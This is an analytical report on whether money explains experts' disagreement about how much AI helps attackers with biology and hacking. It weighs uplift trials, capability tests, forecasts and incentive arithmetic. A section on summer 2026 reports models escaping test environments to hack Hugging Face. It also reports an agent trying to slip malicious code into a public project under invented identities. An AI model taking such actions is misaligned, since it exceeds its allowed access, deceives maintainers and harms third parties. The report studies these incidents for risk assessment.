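The table above contains eight trials, not counting the two exercises without a control group. The simplest way to look for a funding effect is to compare how many trials by developers reported clear uplift with how many trials by everyone else did.

| Who ran the trial | Clear uplift | No clear uplift |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 3 (Anthropic) | 1 (OpenAI) |
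| Anyone else | 1 (Zhang) | 3 (RAND, Los Alamos, Hong) |

Developers reported uplift in three of their four trials, and other researchers in one of their four. This is the reverse of what we would expect if developers were hiding uplift. But chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about half the time, so the pattern gives little support to the view that developers play up danger because fear sells. That estimate comes from Fisher's exact test, which assumes that who runs a trial makes no difference, so that the four positive results were equally likely to land on any four of the eight trials. There are 70 ways to choose four trials from eight. Developers get exactly three of the positive results in 16 of them and all four in one, which gives a probability of 17 in 70. Including equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles it to 34 in 70, a p-value of 0.49.

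With four trials on each side, only a perfect split by funder would be statistically significant (p = 2/70, or about 0.03), so even a strong funding effect could easily go undetected.

The result also depends on debatable labels. Moving the study by Zhang and colleagues into the top row, because Scale AI earns money from developers, lowers the p-value to 0.14. Moving the trial by Hong and colleagues instead, because a developers' association helped to pay for it, raises the p-value to 1. The p-value is also 1 if Anthropic's three trials count as one result, as they arguably should, because the same company's methods and interests are behind all three.

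The results also don't support the charge that philanthropic funding biases studies towards finding uplift. Three of the eight trials have some connection to biosecurity philanthropy (RAND, Hong and Zhang), and one of those reported clear uplift, compared with three of the other five. Adding the two uncontrolled exercises from 2023 would bring the philanthropic total to three out of five, the same as the other group.

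### Model generation, task type and safeguards

The type of task and the age of the model together separate the trials' results perfectly, without any reference to funding. Four trials used written tasks and models released in 2025 or later, and all four reported clear uplift. The other four either used models from 2023 or took place in a laboratory, and none reported clear uplift. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.03, but this overstates the evidence, because anyone who searches for categories that separate eight known results will probably find some. Still, there were reasons to expect both differences in advance, since newer models can provide more information and a beginner at the bench needs more than written advice.

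Hong and colleagues' study illustrates the second point. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can demonstrate a movement that is hard to describe. Participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. At the Los Alamos laboratory, volunteers in early sessions kept getting instructions from a version of ChatGPT with video and voice to press a red button that their equipment did not have.

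Funding is confounded with model generation. OpenAI's inconclusive trial used GPT-4, whereas Anthropic's positive trials used models released at least about two years later. Comparing the results by company makes a difference in technology look like a difference in corporate motives. The participants differed too, since Anthropic's two most recent trials tested trained biologists, who are better placed than novices to notice when a model is wrong.

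Differences in safeguards also make the studies harder to compare. One of the two chatbots in the RAND exercise refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. That study therefore measured what an attacker could get from a protected product in 2023, not what the model could provide without safeguards. OpenAI gave at least its expert participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions, and the models in Hong and colleagues' trial ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. A developer could truthfully cite a study of a protected model as evidence that its product is safe, while a critic could cite a study with reduced safeguards as evidence of what would happen if the safeguards failed or someone released a similar model with open weights.

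To separate the effect of money from these other causes, two teams with different funders would have to test the same model on the same tasks. None of the eight trials repeats another in this way. Anthropic's 2026 trial would be a good one to repeat first, because it reported a large effect, comes from a company that critics accuse of exaggerating, and needed only 33 biologists and no laboratory. Anthropic would have to share its tasks and scoring rules, at least in confidence, with a team it doesn't pay.

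## Whether the warnings and the dismissals came true

People on both sides of the dispute have made claims with known dates about what AI would do for attackers. Anyone can compare those claims with later events, whatever the speaker's motives. Each claim needs two comparisons, one with the harmful things models can do and one with the harm people have suffered, because criminals may ignore a capable model for years or do a lot of damage with a mediocre one.

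### Anthropic's forecast for biology

In July 2023 Anthropic wrote that its models gave attackers little uplift in biology, but that the uplift would probably be large within two or three years if developers added no safeguards. That deadline fell between July 2025 and July 2026.

Anthropic acted as if the forecast were coming true. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The measures Anthropic lists for models at this level include real-time filters, access controls, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security for the trained parameters. But being unable to rule out such help is weaker evidence for the forecast than finding it, and Anthropic was judging its own forecast.

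Better evidence came from outside the company. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes a test of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, which the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio built with 57 virologists. Each expert answered questions from their own speciality. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 53 percent of the experts, and its later model o3 reached the 95th percentile. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio had both received money from Open Philanthropy, but a funder's wishes can have little influence on a multiple-choice score.

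Anthropic was therefore right that models would soon know much more. It is less clear that this knowledge makes beginners much more capable in practice, since the laboratory trials have found no clear gain for them. The forecast was about models without safeguards, so the lack of an attack since then doesn't refute it.

The article in AI Frontiers went further than Anthropic, claiming that publicly available models "increase biorisk by orders of magnitude". Its argument was that a few hundred people had trained at the top virology programmes while hundreds of millions could use a chatbot, which would be roughly a millionfold increase in the number of people with the skills. But the calculation treats a chatbot's good score on written questions as equivalent to a virologist's training.

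Later events can't settle that claim either. If the chance of an attack had been one in a billion each year, a thousandfold increase would raise it to one in a million, and the year and a half since the article would almost certainly have passed without an attack. The authors also predicted that AI would probably reach expert level in computer security soon, which was easier to check. It did so within about a year.

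### The five biological cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025. The 154-page report includes five biological case studies, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) says the users hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. One of the users may have had ties to a state or military research group. Anthropic banned the accounts.

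Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) omits some of this uncertainty when it introduces the five cases by stating that some people are already trying to use AI to do harm.

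A sceptic quoted by The National (2026) complained that Anthropic was again making claims nobody could verify. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't read the conversations. But a company trying to frighten people would have had little reason to admit that the users might be innocent. Anthropic also reported that none of the biological cases involved its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, which doubters could read as an advertisement for those models' safeguards.

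The cases don't fit the best-known warnings very well, because those warnings were mostly about beginners and the *New York Times* describes the users as scientists. Nobody knows what these scientists could have done without Claude, so the cases are evidence that people want this kind of help, but not that it made a difference. As Portside points out, Claude helped them acquire knowledge faster, but someone would still have had to do the laboratory work.

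### Reassurance about biology

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues made the main reassuring claim, finding no immediate risk of a biological attack with AI's help. As far as actual harm is concerned, the claim has held up, since no such attack is publicly known two years later.

Their doubts about specialised design software have proved less accurate. Kaelber, who researches AI-accelerated bioengineering, writes that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. A team that tested 100 designs at the 2022 rate had roughly a 10 percent chance of finding one that worked, while a team that tests two at the 2025 rate has a 75 percent chance.

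Kaelber criticises the "dismissiveness of certain biologists", including some who have designed synthetic viruses. He thinks AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and that moderately skilled people can use them to alter existing viruses. He agrees with the sceptics that the tools can't invent a virus from scratch and that an attacker would still need laboratory supplies. He also distinguishes these tools from chatbots, so the progress in protein design does little to support Anthropic's forecast, which was about chatbots.

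### Mythos and the government's test networks

Claims about computer security are easier to check, because a government can build a network and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, runs tests of this kind.

In April 2026 many commentators, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, dismissed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos as marketing. Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that models had been finding and exploiting security flaws for years. He noted that Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a well-known benchmark where Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had scored 66.6 percent, and called this solid incremental progress. He suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks.

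Newport also relied on reports that small open-weight models could find the same flaws as Mythos. A reader replied under the article that the testers had given those models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint. Mythos, by contrast, had searched whole programs. The testers had called their result an upper bound on what the small models would achieve alone.

The AI Security Institute's results contradict the idea that Mythos was only better at benchmarks. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

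These figures give some support to both descriptions of Mythos, as a modest improvement and as a breakthrough. In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If a model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time and can't retry, it will complete all 32 steps in about 3 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step it will complete them in 19 percent, and at 98 percent in about half. Newport was looking at something like the reliability per step, but an attacker cares more about the chance of completing the whole chain.

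The institute noted that the test network had no active defenders and that Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also started with access to the network, and it failed to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk.

In April, Mythos had shown much less ability than some of the alarm implied. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, whom Newport quotes, wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system, but there was no evidence at that point for an ability that broad. But the limits did not last long. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version had completed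 The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three.

Even the institute had expected slower progress. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how long they take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the projection.

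### The hardest network

In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had stronger security controls and no planted way in.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
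|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

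The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The 12 successes in 12 runs were probably not luck, since a model that succeeded 80 percent of the time would have only about a 7 percent chance of succeeding in all 12. But all the runs were on one network, and another might have been harder.

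This also had no control group, so it was not an uplift study. We can still reasonably infer a large potential uplift for beginners, since the models needed no human help and few beginners could break into a hardened network with only the internet to help them. The uplift for a skilled team is harder to estimate.

Test results support a warning by a company with an obvious stake. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", the company's term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. At about the same time, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported a success rate of 39 percent on hard tasks against real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task at the highest level. The UK institute later judged that its own results supported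 the "Critical" rating, and the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Zero Energy undermines the broader suspicion that developers' warnings about hacking are just advertising. It doesn't settle the dispute about Mythos, because the institute ran Zero Energy on OpenAI's models. The tests in April and May had already done more to refute the dismissals.

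### The intrusions of summer 2026

During the summer, models also broke into real organisations without anyone intending it, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all': Should you worry about autonomous AI hacks?* (2026). In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for data that would help them complete the test. Within days, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models, none of which the targets had noticed. Meta announced one in August.

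The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in the institute's own testing. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. ABC News nevertheless wrote that Mythos 5 had hacked into an unauthorised system.

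Some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a publicity stunt, according to Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe of the institute, which had to admit leaving internet access open and failing to monitor the test as it ran. Hugging Face confirmed that it had been a victim. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had helped spread the claim that small open models could match much of Mythos's analysis. He now argued that the attack proved the need for open, broad access to AI. Both statements suited Hugging Face's business, which distributes open models, but that doesn't make either of them wrong.

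The intrusions are good evidence that models can act against real systems, but weaker evidence that they can carry out sophisticated attacks. In one of Irregular's tests, a model exploited a real website after someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. OpenAI said the model appeared to have used a basic weakness. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the summer's intrusions relied on similarly basic means. The incidents also don't measure uplift, because no attacker was directing the models.

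### Criminals and spies

Meanwhile, attackers were using AI deliberately. Anthropic's September report describes a group that targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic links the group to Russian espionage. In another case, criminals stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company.

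Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. These two cases only weakly support this, because the first group appears to work for a state and the second belonged to a collective already known for large thefts. The attackers also used Anthropic's ordinary models rather than Mythos, so the harm came from products that had caused much less alarm.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. In September Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that there was still no matching rise in early November, when the chief executive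 of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast an "unprecedented" increase in incidents.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure for the rise. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without an increase in total attacks. For example, the number involving AI could grow from 5 to 30 a month while the total stayed at 100.

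The agency said attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. It still called the effect "an uplift in capability", because AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Sceptics and alarmists could therefore both quote the agency accurately in support of their views.

### Stakes and accuracy

The table lists scores for the most specific claims on each side, including the ransomware paper's figure of about 80 percent. That figure was about 2024, so attacks in 2026 are not evidence for it.

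| Date | Claim | Speaker's stake | What models can do | Harm seen by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic: biological uplift likely to be large in two or three years | Sells models | Right on knowledge, unproven for novices in a laboratory | No known attack |
| December 2024 | Peppin and colleagues: no immediate biological risk | Four of 13 authors worked for model developers | Design tools improved faster than they implied | Held up |
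| April 2025 | AI Frontiers: biological risk up by orders of magnitude | Biosecurity and AI safety grants | Unsupported | No known attack |
| April 2025 | AI Frontiers: expert-level cyber skills soon | The same grants | Right | Not part of the claim |
| April 2025 | Siegel and colleagues: AI behind about 80 percent of ransomware | Ties to a security vendor | Not part of the claim | Unsupported |
| November 2025 | UK institute: cyber task length doubles every eight months | Government body, no product | Too slow | Not part of the claim |
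| April 2026 | Friedman: any criminal could hack major infrastructure with such a tool | None obvious | Overstated at the time | Not seen |
| April 2026 | Newport: no evidence that Mythos changed much | None obvious | Overtaken by May | Known attackers mostly used other models |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes: transformation within months | Government agencies | Right | AI-assisted attacks up, size unknown |
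| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra is "Critical" | Sells models | Supported by the UK institute | Not part of the claim |

A speaker's stake was a poor guide to accuracy in these cases. Two developers that could profit from fear were largely right about their own models, while a paper with ties to a security vendor was badly wrong. Friedman and Newport, who had no obvious financial interest, erred in opposite directions. The UK institute, probably the most neutral of the nine speakers, underestimated the pace of progress.

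The subject of a claim was a better guide to whether it came true. Warnings about what models would be able to do mostly came true, and dismissals of those abilities soon looked out of date. On actual harm, the reassuring claims did better, at least in biology. An expert who warned that models would do well on tests and one who doubted that attacks would follow can therefore both point to a good record.

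But ten claims are far too few to rule out an effect of money, and they were not sampled at random, since they are prominent claims that happened to be specific enough to score. LeCun's complaint about "dubious studies" is too vague to include, though he had a stake in playing the danger down. Going back to 2019 would add OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, which would make the developers' record look worse. A fairer test would choose the speakers first and then score all their predictions.

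Models improved quickly throughout these years, so anyone who habitually predicted greater abilities would have scored well, whether they were sincere, paid or guessing. If progress had stalled in 2024, the same predictions would have looked like hype. A single biological attack carried out with AI's help would also overturn the reassuring claims about harm.

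## How much of the split incentives can explain

A speaker's stake was a poor guide to the accuracy of past claims. But listeners have to decide how far to believe a new claim before there is any record to check. A speaker with a motive is more likely to say the same thing whether or not it is true, so listeners should learn less from the claim, even though the motive doesn't make it false.

### What a motive proves

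Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model gives attackers material uplift. A neutral expert would say yes 80 percent of the time if the model does give uplift and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 100 such models, 30 would give uplift, and the expert would say yes to 24 of those and to 14 of the other 70. A yes is therefore right 24 times out of 38, and should raise the listener's estimate from 30 to 63 percent.

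An expert with a stake in alarm might say yes 95 percent of the time when a model gives uplift and 60 percent when it doesn't. Most of this expert's yeses would be false alarms, so a yes should raise the estimate to only 40 percent. A no is much more informative and should lower the estimate to 5 percent, because this expert would rarely say no about a model that gives uplift. The table adds an expert with an equally strong stake in reassurance, who would say yes 40 percent of the time when a model gives uplift and 5 percent when it doesn't.

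| Expert | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| Stake in alarm | 40 percent | 5 percent |
| Stake in reassurance | 77 percent | 21 percent |

A statement against the speaker's own interest should persuade a listener more than the same statement from a neutral expert. Kevin Esvelt's publication of a null result in 2025 therefore counts for more than usual if he benefits from alarm. But the listener has to know what the speaker stands to gain, which is hard with AI developers because they can benefit from looking dangerous as well as from looking safe.

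If an expert would say yes whether or not AI provides uplift, a listener who put the chance of uplift at 30 percent has no reason to change that estimate after hearing the yes. Someone who hears a self-interested warning and concludes that the danger must be small has discounted it too far, because even a completely biased yes is not evidence against uplift.

The right discount also depends on how strong the bias is, which accusers seldom specify. Suppose a stake raised the expert's chances of saying yes to only 85 percent if the claim is true and 30 percent if it is false. A yes would still raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 30 to 55 percent. The forensic experiment on allegiance found a shift, but experts on the same side still disagreed widely, which fits a moderate bias better than an overwhelming one.

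Published data need less of a discount than opinion, because they are harder to distort and readers can redo the arithmetic.

A stake can still affect which data appear. Suppose a funder runs five trials, each with the same chances of finding uplift as the neutral expert, and publishes only a positive result. Even if the model gives no uplift, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one trial will find some. A published success should therefore raise the listener's estimate to only 39 percent, about as high as the opinion of the expert with a stake in alarm would. If the funder had to list every trial publicly before it started, readers would know about the four unpublished trials and could adjust for them.

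### When opposite motives meet

Both sides have something to gain, but even if their biases cancel out, the truth need not lie about halfway between them. In the example, if the expert with a stake in alarm says yes and the one with a stake in reassurance says no, the biases cancel and the listener ends up back at exactly 30 percent. That is what the listener believed at the start, and it has nothing to do with the midpoint between the experts.

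The experts' biases also cancel only if their stakes are equally strong. If the reassuring expert were less biased, and would say no 85 percent of the time without uplift and 35 percent of the time with it, the listener should put the probability of uplift at 22 percent. Nobody has measured whether a biosecurity grant biases judgement more than shares in an AI company or the freedom to run a virology laboratory.

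Counting how many experts agree misleads the listener further if their views share a source. Ten experts with a stake in alarm who all said yes would raise the listener's confidence from 30 to 98 percent, but only if each had reached that view independently. If all ten had based their answer on the same student exercise, they would provide little more evidence than one expert.

Agreement between people with opposite stakes is much more informative. If both experts in the example say yes, the listener should put the probability at 84 percent, and if both say no, at 3 percent. The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to this, because an industry association and a biosecurity funder both paid for it.

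### Forecasters with less at stake

Another way to look for the effect of a stake is to ask the same question of people who have less at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

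The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make a flu virus, the median was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if developers had to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against misuse, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

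Superforecasters don't depend on biosecurity grants or need permission to work with viruses. If those stakes had badly distorted the experts' estimates, the two groups' estimates should have differed. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', but doesn't give the superforecasters' medians.

The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expert group contained people with opposite stakes. The institute recruited from biosecurity think tanks and AI-biosecurity workshops, but also from the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories. If some experts exaggerated and others understated, the median could be unchanged. The superforecasters may also have relied on the experts' published opinions and so picked up any bias in them.

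The predicted dates are more revealing, because an expert who wanted to frighten people would have predicted an early one. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports a smaller survey with similar results. Six experts and five superforecasters estimated the risk that an individual or a group of up to five would cause an epidemic. The median expert put it at 0.2 percent a year, or 0.6 percent if future AI gave such people substantial help with both laboratory work and planning. The uncertainty within each group was much larger than the difference between the groups, and some respondents' ranges didn't overlap.

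Righetti used to work at Open Philanthropy, but deliberately chose experts who had published different views. The bigger problem is that participants read Righetti's estimates before giving their own, which may have drawn both groups towards the same numbers.

Experts and superforecasters have differed much more on other questions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, describes a 2022 tournament in which the median forecast for human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1 percent among biorisk experts and 0.01 percent among superforecasters. The two groups nearly agreed about catastrophes from natural pathogens, at 0.85 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. Forecasters can learn from a long history of natural epidemics, but they have no past case of human extinction to study. Motivated reasoning should have the most effect where evidence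 is thinnest, so it fits this pattern, but selection fits it equally well.

### Predicting a real trial

A later survey separated the virologists from the biosecurity experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues before publication. The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups.

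| | Novices finishing with only the internet | Novices finishing with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Median virologist | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

Virologists overestimated the novices by more than anyone else did, whereas experts who exaggerated the value of their own skills should have expected novices to fail. The virologists also expected a smaller relative benefit from AI than the superforecasters, who thought it would double the success rate. A virologist who says AI adds little may therefore think beginners can already do a lot without it, which is the opposite of protecting the profession's status. However, the samples were small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

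The respondents also estimated the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range became much narrower.

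At least some of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from a lack of evidence. But the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of them may simply have moved towards the group.

Experts in the 2025 survey said the risk would be 1.5 percent once AI matched the top virology team. The later survey began no earlier than August 2025, months after o3 had done so, yet its initial median was still 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different mixes of respondents. Still, it suggests that many respondents to the later survey either had not heard about o3's score or thought it meant less than the earlier group had expected, and neither explanation requires a financial motive.

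Superforecasters have a stake in the question too, including the value of their skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expects AI to beat top human forecasters on one benchmark by 2028, sooner than other groups expect. If that summary is accurate, their forecast goes against their own interest. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute misrepresents its own full report in its summary. Good Judgment also has an interest in the answer, because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

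### What predicts an expert's opinion

Studies of why experts differ have mostly asked about catastrophic risk from AI in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating for the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

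Opinions clearly differed by job type, but pay doesn't clearly explain the pattern. Academics answered much more like industry staff than like safety researchers, although most academics don't draw a company salary. Industry staff also disagreed most strongly with the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86, compared with 2.29 for academics and 2.14 for safety researchers), whereas people protecting their employers from safety rules might be expected to agree with it.

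Field's averages for safety researchers are weak evidence. All nine are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship that hosted the study. About 10 percent of the people invited took part, and those who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about the ideas behind AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about them, and the survey can't separate these two explanations.

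Anonymity is a cleaner check on deliberate exaggeration, because experts can't please a funder or an employer with opinions nobody can trace to them. *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* (2024) introduces a series of anonymous interviews by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement. The experts generally agreed that AI posed new risks but disagreed about how large and immediate they were. In the charity's *Anonymous answers*, one said anything a chatbot could tell you was already on Google. Another feared that within a year AI might be "incredibly skilled at creating bioweapons". At least some of the split is therefore probably sincere. However, the charity chose whom to interview, and anonymity doesn't remove motivated reasoning.

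### Other reasons to disagree

The disagreement predates funding from Open Philanthropy and the AI companies, so that funding cannot have started it. Since the mid-1990s, specialists looking at the same few cases of terrorism with unconventional weapons have divided into optimists, pessimists and a group in between. Even then, however, biodefence budgets gave some of them a stake.

Selection affects who speaks as well as who enters a field. According to Second Thoughts, the people who understand biological attacks best mostly work in laboratories, government agencies or national security and don't write about the subject publicly. Advocacy and policy groups write about it instead, and they have incentives to concentrate on worst cases. The public debate could therefore be more alarmed than the profession even if no one had changed their mind.

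People may also have different attackers in mind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, helped organise and fund. Some participants worried that chatbots would help a wider range of people, while others worried that specialised design software would extend what sophisticated groups could do. Someone thinking of a lone beginner can doubt the danger while someone thinking of a state laboratory takes it seriously, and both may be right.

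An expert who says that models have become capable and one who says that attacks remain unlikely are answering different questions, as the scorecard of past claims showed. Time horizons matter too. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years. A hypothetical constant risk of 0.03 percent a year adds up to 3 percent over a century but 26 percent over a millennium. The answer format can matter even more. A discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* mentions a survey of the public in which changing the format lowered estimates of AI extinction risk by a factor of about a million, far more than any plausible effect of a grant.

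People with similar interests can still disagree because they make different technical assumptions. Second Thoughts asked two biosecurity specialists how many Americans had the skills and access to misuse published viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started with a larger population that included people in industry, but applied three strict filters that together kept one person in 10,000, leaving 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step was and whether colleagues would notice unauthorised work. Such disagreements can explain the roughly hundredfold gap between the estimates without any difference in funding.

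Experts also see different evidence. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting said that the research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and used models from 2022. Staff at an AI company may have used a model for months before an outside biologist can try it. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that he still met security experts who had never heard of the virology test on which AI had outscored the specialists.

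Some evidence is secret. Moulange pointed out that only people inside governments know how often terrorists have tried to obtain biological weapons. He cited public testimony to a Senate committee by Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, that classified records contained evidence of a desire to use such weapons strategically. That evidence would give someone with a security clearance good reason to worry more than an outsider, but evidence of intent doesn't show how much AI would help.

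### Observations that would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence so far compares different people at one moment, so it can't show whether a stake changed anyone's mind. Several feasible studies could test this better.

| What to observe | Expected if incentives cause much of the split | Expected if they cause little |
|---|---|---|
| The same people before and after a change of funder, compared with colleagues whose funding stayed the same | Only those with a new funder move towards its interests | Both groups move together |
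| Applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed it | Winners' claims drift towards the funder's concerns | No lasting difference |
| The same people's public statements and anonymous forecasts, with a reward for accuracy | Public claims lean further towards the stake | The two match |
| A preregistered trial funded by both sides, with written predictions of how each result would change people's minds | People update on welcome results and ignore unwelcome ones | People update as they promised |
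| Sceptics with security clearances reading the secret evidence | They still disagree with the people who rely on it | The two groups converge |

Testing whether experts' estimates shift when their funder changes requires a comparison group, because new models and results alter everyone's views. Suppose an analyst leaves a biosecurity nonprofit for an AI company and lowers an estimate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent over the next year. If former colleagues lowered theirs from 1 percent to 0.6 percent in the same period, the move explains very little of the change. A new employer also brings new information and colleagues, so the best cases are people who keep the same job while the source of their salary changes. SecureBio's grant from the OpenAI Foundation came close to this for some of its staff.

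If experts say the same things in private as in public, that would be evidence only against deliberate exaggeration. The trial with written predictions is a better test of motivated reasoning. If people say beforehand that a null result would halve their estimate, then find a reason to disregard one, different starting beliefs can't easily explain the dismissal. Researchers would have to apply the same standard to people who said a positive result would worry them more.

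Disagreement could persist even when everyone cooperates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century tried to find out why. Participants in a similar project on uplift would first need to agree on the attacker, the date and the amount of harm they meant. Any disagreement this resolved would have been about the question rather than the evidence or anyone's interests.

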